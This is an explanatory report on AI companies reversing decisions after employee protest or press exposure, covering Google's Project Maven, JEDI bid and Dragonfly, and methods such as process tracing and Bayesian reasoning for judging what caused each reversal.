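# When AI companies reverse course after employee protest or press exposure

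## What counts as a company backing down under pressure, and how can the cause be shown?

AI companies have sometimes dropped or revised decisions after employees objected to them or journalists exposed them. The best documented cases are Google's exit from Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme for analysing drone imagery, the end of Google's Dragonfly search engine for China, and OpenAI's reversal in 2024 on terms that put departing employees' equity at risk. AI governance researchers study these cases partly because the law is a weak check on the companies. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that states often have more reason to rely on powerful technology firms than to constrain them, and that the firms' researchers and engineers therefore deserve more attention as a source of restraint.

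It is usually easy to show that a company changed course after an outcry, but much harder to show that the outcry was the cause, and the people involved rarely agree. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI (the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure), a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. According to Gizmodo's *Google Drops Bid for Massive Military Cloud Computing Contract Amid Employee Pressure*, a Google spokesman said that the company could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, the ethical rules it had published that June, and that parts of the contract fell outside its government certifications. The Tech Workers Coalition, which campaigns for employees to have a say in such decisions, instead attributed the withdrawal to "sustained" pressure from workers, as Nix (2018) reported in *Google won’t bid on $10 billion Pentagon cloud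 computing deal*. In a tweet reproduced by CircleID (2018), the coalition also said that Google had fully intended to bid and that its executives had spent a good deal of time courting military officials.

Both sides had something to gain from their own version. Managers would rather appear to follow their principles than give in to petitions, and a campaign group attracts members by winning. The two versions also conflict less than they seem to, because Google published the AI Principles only after its staff protested against Maven.

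### Reversals and pressures

A reversal occurs when a company abandons or materially changes a decision that it had made, defended or begun to carry out. Google's withdrawal from JEDI was a reversal if the coalition was right that the company had been working towards a bid, but not if managers had only considered the contract and decided against it. A partial reversal changes the terms of a decision without abandoning it, as when a company keeps a military contract but adds a clause ruling out certain uses. Partial reversals are easy to overcount because new wording may change little in practice.

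Employee protest is collective objection by a company's own staff through petitions, open letters, refusals to work, or resignations. Press exposure is the publication of facts or documents that a company had kept from the public or from most of its staff. A column attacking an already public contract may hurt the company, but it counts as criticism rather than exposure.

Protest by AI researchers is a wider category than protest by employees. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes a boycott in April 2018 in which 50 signatories refused all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon made clear that it would not work on such weapons. The signatories were outsiders who could withhold their cooperation and good opinion, whereas employees can withhold their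 work.

Companies also face pressure from customers who can cancel, legislators who can threaten a new law, regulators who can investigate, and rivals who can offer better terms to the same clients or staff. One leaked document may set off all of these within a week, so a reversal that follows a leak could owe more to a nervous customer than to a well-publicized petition. The effects of employee protest and press exposure are particularly hard to separate, because employees may learn about a project from a newspaper whose reporter learned about it from an employee.

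### Why a company might listen to its staff

Most employees who dislike one of their employer's contracts cannot stop it. The argument that AI staff are different rests on their bargaining power, which Belfield, borrowing from labour economics, treats as the ability to impose losses on the other side for failing to agree while avoiding or absorbing one's own. By this account, AI researchers had strong bargaining power at the end of the 2010s. Few people could do the work, and a company could not keep operating with only a few of them. The large technology firms also sold to the public, which made them more sensitive to bad publicity than a contractor with a few large clients. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said in 2019 that researchers should "vote with their feet", because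 they were in short supply.

Top AI researchers are still scarce. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Such departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes the biggest technology firms as "spending lavishly" on top technical talent. Leading researchers can leave, but it is less clear whether many would leave over a contract. The main motives in Axios' account include pay, computing power and influence over what gets built, though ideological differences also play a part. But in a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology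 workers.

Staff also have inside knowledge. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that in at least 90% of its cases, the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation that had done wrong. Such knowledge can matter even when a company has broken no law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a developer that releases a model without following its own safety protocol, which may be dangerous and against company policy but still legal. A regulator might have no case against the developer, but an employee with a copy of the protocol could still embarrass it.

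The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the standard vocabulary for how people respond to an organisation they are unhappy with. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. A public resignation combines the two. Exit works roughly as a market does, because enough departures hurt the company even if nobody explains them. Voice is closer to politics, because it consists of complaints, arguments and proposals. Exit and voice can strengthen each other, as when a petition carries more weight because its signatories could all find new jobs quickly. They can also weaken each other, since a company that loses its most determined critics may find the remaining staff easier to manage.

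Hirschman's scheme covers both customers and workers, but workers are weaker in at least one respect, because their employer controls their pay, promotion and dismissal. Belfield points to low union membership in technology companies and to non-disclosure agreements, which can keep people quiet even after they leave. He also expected that a growing supply of graduates, or a shift from research to routine implementation, might erode employees' bargaining power. In 2025, Reis cited some evidence, mostly non-academic, that big AI companies were doing more military work with less resistance from their workers. Axios found that some of the researchers in demand in 2026 worry that AI will automate enough of their own work to weaken their bargaining power.

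### Four tests of cause

Even if staff had the bargaining power to force a reversal, that does not show that they did so in a particular case. Attribution means judging how far a given pressure caused a reversal, and the main obstacle is the rival explanation, a cause other than the pressure that could have produced the same result. Political scientists who study single events use a method called process tracing, in which they go through the evidence from one case step by step and ask which explanation fits it best. For corporate reversals the method comes down to four tests, and the JEDI withdrawal is a fair case to try them on.

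A protest cannot have caused a decision that managers had already made, though managers may retreat because they expect a protest. In that case, the relevant starting point is when they began to expect it. Google withdrew months after the Maven protests, so the order of events is consistent with the protests being a cause. The timing is less helpful. Detrick (2018) wrote in *Fortune* that it was unclear why Google had acted just four days before bids were due, but a deadline forces a decision whatever the reasons behind it. A withdrawal the morning after a new petition would have been stronger evidence that protest was the cause.

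One kind of evidence is what the decision-makers said, especially in private. Private statements are better evidence than public ones, which are written for an audience, though people flatter and deceive in private too. The most useful statements are those in which decision-makers explain how the pressure changed their minds. Fairfield (2015) praises a study of South Africa's transition to democracy in which business leaders said they had come to see democracy as the only way to end the disruption from strikes and protests. Employers have little obvious reason to invent that explanation, since it could encourage more strikes. There is no statement this direct about Google's withdrawal from the competition for the JEDI contract. Gizmodo relayed a report from the trade publication Defense One that Google had pursued the contract quietly because it feared a strong reaction from its staff. If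 that is right, managers were considering their employees' reaction well before the withdrawal, but it doesn't show that employee pressure caused the withdrawal.

It is harder to show that pressure caused a reversal when another explanation fits as well. This weakens the workers' account of why Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI. Google lagged behind Amazon and Microsoft in obtaining government security authorisations, as Nix noted, and observers widely expected Amazon to win. A company that expects to lose has good reason to drop out, and to cite its values when it does. A Google spokesperson also said the company could have made a compelling offer for parts of the work if the Pentagon had split the contract. This suggests that Google was not retreating from military business altogether, although it might have hoped to choose the parts its staff would tolerate.

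Another way to test whether pressure caused a reversal is to compare it with a similar case where there was no pressure. For Google's withdrawal from JEDI, the ideal comparison would be a company that lacked the same certifications but whose employees were content. If that company also withdrew, this would suggest that the protest was unnecessary. Real cases never match that closely, but a comparison within Google is still of some use. In October 2018 the company was continuing with Dragonfly, which critics thought violated the same AI Principles. The Principles alone therefore explain little about why one project stopped and the other continued. The comparison also has to include protests that failed, because looking only at famous victories makes pressure seem more effective than it is.

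Passing some tests supports an explanation far more than passing others. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera used the term *hoop test* for one that an explanation must pass to stay in contention. The order of events is usually a hoop test. Pressure that came after a reversal can't explain it, but pressure that came first is only weak evidence, because many things happen before any reversal. Passing what he called a *smoking-gun test* nearly settles the question. An explanation would pass if, for example, the chief executive had emailed the board the night before a cancellation to say that the contract had to go because the research team was about to resign. Failing to find such an email wouldn't rule the explanation out, since companies seldom let outsiders read their correspondence.

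Most evidence is weaker than either. Van Evera calls such evidence a *straw in the wind*. The Defense One report is an example, because it favours the workers' account without ruling out the other one. Several pieces of evidence like this can add up to a strong case if they support the same explanation and come from separate sources. Van Evera's last category, the *doubly decisive* test, confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest, but social scientists hardly ever find a single piece of evidence that does both.

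### A worked example

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would do without these categories altogether. In their view evidence supports an explanation to a greater or lesser degree, and the way to find the degree is to imagine that each explanation in turn is true and ask how surprising the evidence would then be. Bayes' rule, the basic formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns the answers into a conclusion:

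*odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if pressure caused the reversal ÷ probability of the evidence if the rival explanation is true)*

In an invented example, a company cancels a contract for surveillance software a month after a staff petition against it. Suppose there are only two possible explanations, that the petition caused the cancellation or that the contract was losing money, and that they seem equally likely at first, so the odds are 1 to 1. Then somebody leaks a message in which an executive says the petition was the reason. Suppose such a message had a 20% chance of coming to light if the petition was the cause, and a 5% chance if the cause was money. The likelihood ratio is the first chance divided by the second, 20 ÷ 5 = 4. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives 4 to 1 in favour of the petition, a probability of 4 in 5, or 80%.

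The 5% may be too low, because it assumes that an executive would hardly ever credit the petition falsely. The company might have been trying to hire researchers that month and wanted a reputation for listening to staff. Or the executive might have preferred to tell investors about a principled choice rather than a product that nobody wanted. Either motive would make the message more likely even if money was the real cause, so the message would be weaker evidence that the petition worked.

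| How far the admission served the company | Chance of the message if the petition was the cause | Chance of the message if money was the cause | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the petition was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 20% | 5% | 4 | 80% |
| Somewhat | 20% | 10% | 2 | 67% |
| So much that an executive would have written it anyway | 20% | 20% | 1 | 50% |

In the last row, we learn nothing from the leak. This is why Fairfield and Charman advise treating the evidence as the fact that a particular person, with particular incentives, made a particular statement, and not as the statement itself.

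Even the 80% rests on modest evidence. Fairfield and Charman regard a ratio of 4 as worth noticing but not decisive, and suggest something like 1,000 to 1 for evidence that strongly favours one explanation. The 80% also depends on the starting odds. Someone who knew that the company had already cancelled several loss-making contracts might start with odds of 1 to 3 that the petition was the cause, and the message, even at its full ratio of 4, would raise those odds only to 4 to 3, or about 57%. If five newspapers then reported the admission, all relying on the one leaked message, their articles would barely move the odds, because anyone who had already counted the message should expect them whichever explanation is true.

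The invented case is also simpler than real ones, in which a petition and a financial loss may both have contributed. Fairfield and Charman suggest listing the mixtures as separate explanations (mostly the petition, mostly the money, both about equally) and comparing them. They admit that any numbers a researcher assigns to this kind of evidence are somewhat arbitrary. The exercise is most useful when two people disagree, because they have to say whether they differ about the initial odds or about how likely an executive was to write that message anyway.

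## Why did Google give up its Project Maven contract in 2018?

The evidence about Project Maven is much better than the evidence about JEDI, largely because Google's staff leaked so much of it. Journalists obtained executives' emails about the contract, an internal work timeline, and accounts of the meeting where Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, said the company would not renew it. This material makes it hard to believe that Google would have given up the contract if nobody had objected. It is less clear whether the company was responding mainly to its staff or to bad publicity.

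### What Google supplied, and for how much

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017 to get machine learning into military use quickly. The project began with drone video because the Pentagon was collecting more of it than human analysts could watch (Conger and Cameron, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*). The Pentagon wanted software that would pick out objects in as many as 38 categories, including vehicles and people, and flag them for an analyst. Engineers build such a detector by training a neural network on many example images until it can classify new objects by their resemblance to familiar ones. Colonel Drew Cukor, Maven's chief, expected analysts to get through two or three times as much data in the same time (C4ISRNET, 2018).

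Google won a share of this work in September 2017. When the contract became public, the company said it was providing programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, to help detect objects in unclassified images, and that the technology was "for non-offensive uses only". This sounded as if Google were just supplying free software, but The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes an internal timeline in which Google engineers continually improved the product with the military, including its user interface. In October 2017, a team visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who were to start testing it the following June.

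"Non-offensive" was also a generous description. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) reported that the project aimed to help analysts interpret images from 1,100 drones so that the military could better target its bombing of the Islamic State. Although software that flags a truck for human review does not fire weapons, it may well affect which truck gets hit.

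Greene told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million, but leaked emails from September 2017 give larger figures. Aileen Black, who worked in defence sales at Google, put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. She expected spending to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue, although Black's wording ("spend is budgeted at 250 M per year") could also refer to the Pentagon's total budget for Maven.

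Much of the contract's value was in what it might lead to. Black called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, apparently meaning JEDI. She also wrote that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which she described as "priceless".

### How the protest grew

Most Google staff outside the cloud division learned of the Project Maven contract only in February 2018, five months after the company signed it, when questions began to spread on internal message boards. Google had taken the work through ECS Federal, a staffing firm in Virginia, on terms that prevented press releases without mutual consent.

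Early that year nine influential engineers in the cloud division also refused to build an air gap, a security feature that keeps one customer's data on physically separate machines. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) cites one person who said Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, agreed to postpone the feature, and another who said the group got the feature's scope reduced. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that the engineers' boycott, though not a refusal to work on Maven itself, helped set off the larger protests.

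Gizmodo and The Intercept published stories about the contract on 6 March. Google replied that it was developing "policies and safeguards" for military uses of machine learning, and Greene defended the project at a staff meeting soon afterwards. Employees then wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to cancel Maven and to adopt and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology" (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). The letter's best-known line is that "Google should not be in the business of war". It also warned that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" (Silicon UK, *Google Staff Quit Over Military Drone Project*).

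Accounts differ on the number of signatures mainly because people kept signing the letter. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported more than 3,100 on 4 April, including dozens of senior engineers. There were nearly 4,000 by mid-May and more than 4,000 by the start of June. Some accounts give about 4,600, which is most likely a later count of the same letter. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees, according to Data Center Knowledge, so 4,000 signatures would be 4.7% of the workforce and 4,600 would be 5.4%.

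In the second week of April, Greene told a staff meeting that she was sorry the company had signed the contract without ethical guidelines, and she promised to take on no more work like Maven until it had some. Fortune (2018) took this account from Defense One, which relied on unnamed sources.

In mid-May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven, which it described as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. One had concluded that "the strongest possible statement I could take against this was to leave". Some of the employees objected to AI in drone warfare, and others to what they saw as growing secrecy among executives. A few grievances were unrelated to Maven, such as Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference.

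The Intercept published the executives' emails on 31 May. The next day, Greene told her division at its weekly meeting that Google would not renew the contract.

### What Google conceded

Google decided to let its Maven contract run out in March 2019, with no follow-on. Staff had asked for immediate cancellation, but engineers were to keep working on the project for the remaining nine months. People with knowledge of the decision told The Intercept that the company had not promised to refuse other military contracts involving AI. After Google's contract ended, the company that took over ran part of the work on ordinary Google cloud servers (The Intercept, 2019). The decision was still a reversal, because Google gave up a line of business that its managers had defended in public and planned to expand.

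The letter also demanded a policy. On 7 June Google published its AI Principles, which set out seven broad objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and listed four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy. Three of these were weapons and other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The remaining item, on technology likely to cause overall harm, was much weaker, because Google would still go ahead despite a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

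Google said in the same document that it would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and that it would look for more such work. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) told customers that the company would not support AI for "weaponized systems" and would therefore turn down certain types of government contract.

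The pledge was narrower than what the staff had asked for, and it might not have ruled out Maven. Whether it would have depends largely on the words "principal purpose" and "directly". If the principal purpose of Maven's software was to sort video for human analysts, as Google had always maintained, a lawyer could argue that it only facilitated injury indirectly. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, thought it unclear whether the principles could stop Google from pursuing similar programmes, although many activists welcomed them. The principles were also easy to change. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025 and agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks.

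### Protest or the calendar?

At the meeting on 1 June, Greene gave two accounts of why Maven was ending. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes a Gizmodo report in which three people recalled her saying that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been "terrible for the company". She added that Google had taken the contract when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. But Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) quotes her as telling the same audience, "We've always said this was an 18-month contract".

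The second account is true but incomplete. Black had described an 18-month deal in September 2017, so nobody invented the end date to save face. But a fixed term explains only when the contract ended, not why Google did not want another one. Its sales staff had expected the work to grow, and in April the Pentagon gave Maven an extra $100 million. Google was also trying hard to break into government cloud computing, so it would be surprising if it turned down more of this work only because the term was ending. The emails are strong evidence that Google had not always meant to stop in 2019, although salespeople tend to be optimistic about their own deals and the forecast was nine months old when Google decided not to continue.

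Greene had little reason to invent her remark about the backlash, just as the South African employers in Fairfield's example had little reason to invent their explanation. She had put government contracts at the centre of her strategy and was still pursuing JEDI, and telling employees that their complaints had hurt the company could only encourage more of them. But she was also addressing an unhappy division and may have wanted to seem responsive. The remark also comes second-hand, from three anonymous people who may have sympathised with the protest. Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) and reports in several other outlets repeat Gizmodo's account, so they don't confirm it.

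As reported, Greene was explaining why Google would not take on Maven if it were choosing again, which is close to a reason for not renewing the contract but not the same. "Backlash" could also mean the petition, the newspaper coverage or both. Her remark is nearly conclusive evidence for the effect of inside and outside pressure taken together, but much weaker evidence for the effect of employee protest on its own.

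The order of events fits an explanation based on pressure. Greene defended the contract in March, made further work conditional on ethical guidelines about a week after the letter became public, and ruled out renewal once people had begun to resign. We would expect a gradual retreat like this if the pressure to stop was growing. The leaked emails of 31 May cannot have started the retreat, because it was already under way, though they may have hastened the announcement.

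Most of the rival explanations fit the evidence poorly. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have been dissatisfied with Google. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that the Maven team kept using the company's algorithms after the contract ended. Google was not abandoning military customers in general either, since it was still trying to win JEDI. Any ethical rethink by its managers was itself partly a result of the protest, because the internal backlash prompted Pichai to have principles drafted, according to Data Center Knowledge. The strongest rival explanation is the wider public anger in the spring of 2018 over technology companies' use of personal data. It could have made Google unusually nervous about bad publicity, and a protest of the same size in a calmer year might have achieved less.

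Amazon and Microsoft offer a rough comparison. According to Black's emails, Amazon's cloud division had some Maven-related work, and Microsoft was among the companies that Cukor enlisted. Tech workers petitioned both companies over military contracts, but neither had a revolt over Maven on the scale of Google's, and Kraus writes that both were happy to take Google's place. We would expect this if protest drove Google's decision. However, Amazon and Microsoft already held high-level security authorisations and had more government business to lose, so they might have stayed even if their staff had been angrier.

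All this makes it very likely that pressure caused the non-renewal. The protesters were a small share of the workforce, and a dozen resignations out of 85,000 employees would not have slowed the company down. But the signatories included senior engineers, nine of their colleagues had already shown that they would refuse work, and one of Alphabet's AI research labs had distanced itself from the project. Giving up Maven also cost Google little in the short run. The company stood to earn $15 million over a year and a half, roughly the pay of twenty or thirty AI specialists at the salaries of the time. Managers could have concluded that the contract was not worth the trouble even if they didn't expect a mass walkout.

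### What the press added

Maven had come up on an internal Google mailing list the week before Gizmodo's first story, and employees were already angry. The nine engineers won at least a delay to the air gap months before Bloomberg wrote about them. So employees could change their managers' decisions without publicity, at least about which feature to build next.

Executives had worried about the press from the beginning, though. In the emails of September 2017, Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google's cloud division, called the contract "red meat to the media" and feared a story that Google was secretly building AI weapons. She wanted to protect the friendly image of AI that she and Greene had been promoting. Google never released the news itself, although Black warned that it would come out eventually and asked, "Wouldn't it be best to have it released on our terms?" In the passages that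 The Intercept published, the executives discuss journalists at length but hardly mention their own employees. They seem to have expected bad publicity but not a revolt by their staff. Tyler Breisacher, a developer who resigned in April, told Bloomberg that managers seemed surprised by how controversial the project was.

Press exposure also damaged the managers' credibility with staff. Employees who had heard Greene's figure of $9 million learned from journalists that it was wrong. On 8 June she admitted in an internal email that the contract "actually was a different number". She said she had not corrected the figure earlier because a correction would leak and start another "press cycle".

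Publicity also led academics outside Google to object. More than 700 had signed a letter against the contract by the time of Greene's announcement, and the total later passed 1,000. Google hired from the same research community, so their opposition gave some weight to the employees' warning that the contract would hurt the company's ability to compete for talent.

Reporters depended on employees for much of what they published, including the resignation letters and the accounts of Greene's meetings, so the press was not a separate source of pressure. Most plausibly, staff supplied the objection and most of the information, and the coverage made it harder for Google to ignore them. Without the coverage, Greene might have settled the matter with her promise of guidelines in April. We can't test that, since no similar contract at Google stayed secret while its staff protested.

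### The withdrawal from JEDI

Google kept pursuing JEDI for another four months. It dropped out on 8 October, citing its AI Principles and the certifications it lacked. Google also complained that the Pentagon would not split the contract, but Detrick reports that other bidders wanted a split too.

Google's appeal to its principles had some substance. With Maven, Google at least knew what its software was for. The winner of JEDI would host many military systems, including some not yet built, and would have little control over their use. Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that the new cloud would "revolutionize how we fight and win wars", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*. Google had just promised not to build AI for weapons, and it could reasonably doubt that it would be able to keep that promise if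 it won the contract.

Employee protest probably worsened Google's problems with security certification, which might otherwise be a separate, commercial explanation for its withdrawal from Maven. Google had only provisional approval to handle government data at a "moderate" level of security, according to Firstpost. The nine engineers had refused to build a feature that Google needed for higher certification, and by giving up Maven the company may also have lost the faster approval that Black considered priceless.

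Protest probably contributed to Google's decision to drop out of JEDI, mainly because it had produced the AI Principles, but Google could easily have dropped out without it. Google was already behind in March, when Conger and Cameron pointed out that its main competitors had cloud products for secret data and it did not. Bloomberg was told that the air gap was not technically very difficult and that Google could easily find other engineers to build it. Pichai had met senior defence officials the week before the withdrawal to ease the tension over Maven, which suggests he still wanted the Pentagon's business.

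### The case against the protesters

Google defended Maven by saying that the software was "intended to save lives" and to spare people tedious work. It also argued that leaving would achieve little, because the military could use Google's open-source software anyway. But the Pentagon had agreed to pay millions for Google's engineers to adapt that software, which suggests that the free version was not enough. Supporters inside the company could put their case at several debates that Greene and others organised that spring. Speakers on both sides discussed how hard it was to write a policy on the ethical use of machine learning. About 95% of employees never signed the letter, although that is weak evidence of how many supported the contract.

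Robert Work, who had left the Pentagon by then, accused Google's employees of creating a "moral hazard". He said they worried that drone analysis might one day contribute to someone's death, but the same analysis might save 500 Americans, allies or innocent civilians from an attack. He argued that refusing to help can also lead to deaths, and that the people who refuse do not have to see the victims. This is a serious objection to any policy of avoiding all military work, but it is weaker against employees whose main complaint was that Google had taken on the work in secret and without any rules.

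Others in Washington thought Google was being inconsistent or unpatriotic. CNAS's *Relax, Google, the Robot Army Isn’t Here Yet* (2018) mocked the company for grandly defending a life-saving project in April and renouncing it just as grandly less than two months later. William Schneider Jr., a former Reagan administration official, said that visitors to Google's offices might find somewhere to charge a Fitbit but no American flags. He spoke at a briefing funded by Google's competitors Microsoft and Oracle.

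The gravest accusation against Google came after a US drone strike killed ten Afghan civilians during the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who blamed Google's resistance, saying the ten would have lived if the project had put AI on drone cameras without delay. It is hard to see how he could know this. In Maven's early deployments, more than half of the software's detections were wrong, and the team kept using Google's algorithms until early 2020 anyway. His claim holds only if a few more years of Google's help would have produced a system good enough to recognise the ten as civilians, and if the officers in charge would have held their fire because of it.

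A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained to Manson, "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how." Kraus thinks this is easy to answer, because software can spot civilians whom a tired analyst would miss. But he also points out that faster targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes, including where civilians are at risk, and that the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

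## What ended Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China?

On 1 August 2018, eight weeks after Google published its AI Principles, The Intercept (2018) revealed that the company was building a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. By the end of the year Google had moved many of the engineers to other work, and in July 2019 one of its executives told the Senate that the project was over. Employees had protested for months in between, and campaigners gave them much of the credit. But Google never gave a reason for stopping, and it didn't have the permission from Beijing that it needed to launch.

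### What Google was building

Google had run a censored search engine in China before, starting in 2006. At a congressional hearing that February, a Republican congressman called the company "evil's accomplice", but Google kept the service running until March 2010. It then withdrew the service from mainland China, citing the government's limits on free speech, its blocking of websites and the hacking of Google's systems. Sergey Brin, Google's Soviet-born co-founder, had argued for leaving. After the withdrawal, the Great Firewall, the state's system for blocking foreign websites, kept most people in China from reaching Google's search engine.

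Sundar Pichai, who became chief executive in 2015, wanted Google to return to China. He and a few other executives began discussing a censored search engine in 2016, and engineers started on a prototype early in 2017. Their phone app removed any website that the Great Firewall blocked, such as Wikipedia or the BBC, from the first page of results, and displayed a notice that some results might be missing for legal reasons. It returned nothing for queries on a blacklist. The blacklist included the Mandarin for "human rights", "student protest" and "Nobel Prize", according to The Intercept's *Google China Prototype Links Searches to Phone Numbers* (2018).

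The same article reported that prototypes linked each person's searches to their phone number. Google planned to run the service with a Chinese partner company, which would have made the data accessible to the Chinese authorities. The police could then have found out who had searched for a forbidden subject.

Google's managers thought the service would still do more good than harm. Ben Gomes, the head of search, told the Dragonfly team that China was the biggest opportunity to serve more people, and Pichai later told Congress that giving people more information had been very positive in every country where Google operated. This argument is reasonable for a search engine that only omits results, since someone looking for medical advice would lose little from a ban on dissidents' websites, but it is weaker for one that supplies false information. A Google source said the company had built in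 a system to replace weather and pollution readings with figures from a provider in Beijing, which the source feared would understate air pollution.

Only about 300 of Google's 88,000 employees knew of Dragonfly before the leak. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) describes high-level meetings at which nobody took written notes, and warnings to some staff that they could lose their jobs for discussing Dragonfly with colleagues outside the project. An employee told the reporter that the leadership's "biggest fear was that internal opposition would slow our operations." If so, managers were guarding against a staff protest at least a year before it happened.

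### From the leak to the signed letter

Most employees learned about Dragonfly from the news. By mid-August about 1,400 of them, 1.6% of the workforce, had signed an internal letter complaining that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work. Some of the organisers had also led the protest against Maven. They pointed out that Google had kept developing Dragonfly after adopting the AI Principles, and concluded that principles were not enough.

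The signatories of the August letter asked for an ombudsperson, more openness about what Google was building, and an ethics review that included ordinary employees. They did not ask Google to cancel the search engine. BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company’s Secret, Censored Search Engine* quotes the email circulated with the demands, in which two employees wrote that "this is not about Dragonfly specifically". Employees did not demand cancellation until November, although Gizmodo's *Google Employees Demand Company Kill Censored Chinese Search Product* later described the August letter as a polite request to drop the project.

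At a staff meeting on 16 August, Pichai answered that Dragonfly had been "in an exploration stage for quite a while now" and that Google was "not close to launching a search product in China", according to two people who heard him. If that were accurate, Google would have had no decision to reverse. But The Intercept's *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google’s Official Story on China* (2018) records Gomes telling the team on 18 July that he hoped to launch in six to nine months, and wanted a version that could be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed" if the chance came sooner. Google had also shown prototypes to Chinese officials. It had plainly gone well beyond exploring the idea, even if it hadn't formally approved a launch.

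Brin told the same staff meeting that he had known nothing about Dragonfly until the press exposed it. *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* (Gallagher, 2018) reports that Google sources suspected some executives of deliberately hiding the project from him. Gallagher, who worked on The Intercept's reporting, could not establish how much the other directors knew. The leak may therefore have informed a board member with a record of opposing censorship, although there is no sign that Brin tried to stop the project afterwards.

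By mid-September, about five employees had resigned over Dragonfly. One of them, senior research scientist Jack Poulson, called it "a forfeiture of our values" in his resignation letter. Managers meanwhile tried to keep details of the project from spreading. When an internal memo describing it began to circulate, the human resources department emailed employees, ordering them to delete their copies. Recipients told The Intercept (2018) that the department tracked when the emails were opened.

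The organisers had kept their campaign inside the company because they thought they would get further with managers away from the media. They went public after executives would not answer their questions for three months. On 27 November, 11 employees published a letter under their own names demanding that Google cancel Dragonfly. They argued that if Google gave in to China, it would find it harder to refuse other governments. The Intercept's *Hundreds of Google Employees Tell Bosses to Cancel Censored Search Amid Worldwide* (2018) reported 445 signatures by the next afternoon, including those of two directors, 36 managers and 70 senior engineers. The total later reached 743, about half as many as in August, but many of the August signatories had been anonymous.

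Amnesty International held protests outside Google offices on the day the employees' letter appeared. Fourteen rights groups had condemned Dragonfly in August, and more than 60 wrote to Pichai on 11 December, backing the employees' demand and complaining that Google's October reply to them had avoided the substance (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018). The number of groups eventually passed 70.

Politicians had reacted before any of these campaigns organised. Six senators from both parties called the plan "deeply troubling" within days of the leak, and 16 members of Congress demanded information in September. On 4 October Vice President Mike Pence called on Google to "immediately end development" of the app.

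### How the privacy team cut off the data

Google's privacy staff had objected to Dragonfly long before this, without success. In January 2017 Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had been at Google for 14 years, took on the privacy review required for every new Google product. He and his colleagues wrote a report of more than a dozen pages. It concluded that the authorities would expect Google to work as part of China's system of policing and surveillance, and that the company would find it hard or impossible to refuse. Zunger said that Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, wanted the review to be a formality. Three other people who had worked on the project supported Zunger's account. Senior managers repeatedly postponed the meeting where he was to present the report, then held it in June 2017 without telling him. Development continued, and Zunger left for another job.

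The second confrontation was about data. The Intercept described it in *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (December 2018). In 2008 Google had bought 265.com, a Chinese web directory that the Great Firewall did not block. The site's search box passed queries on to Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine, but Google apparently stored a copy of each query first.

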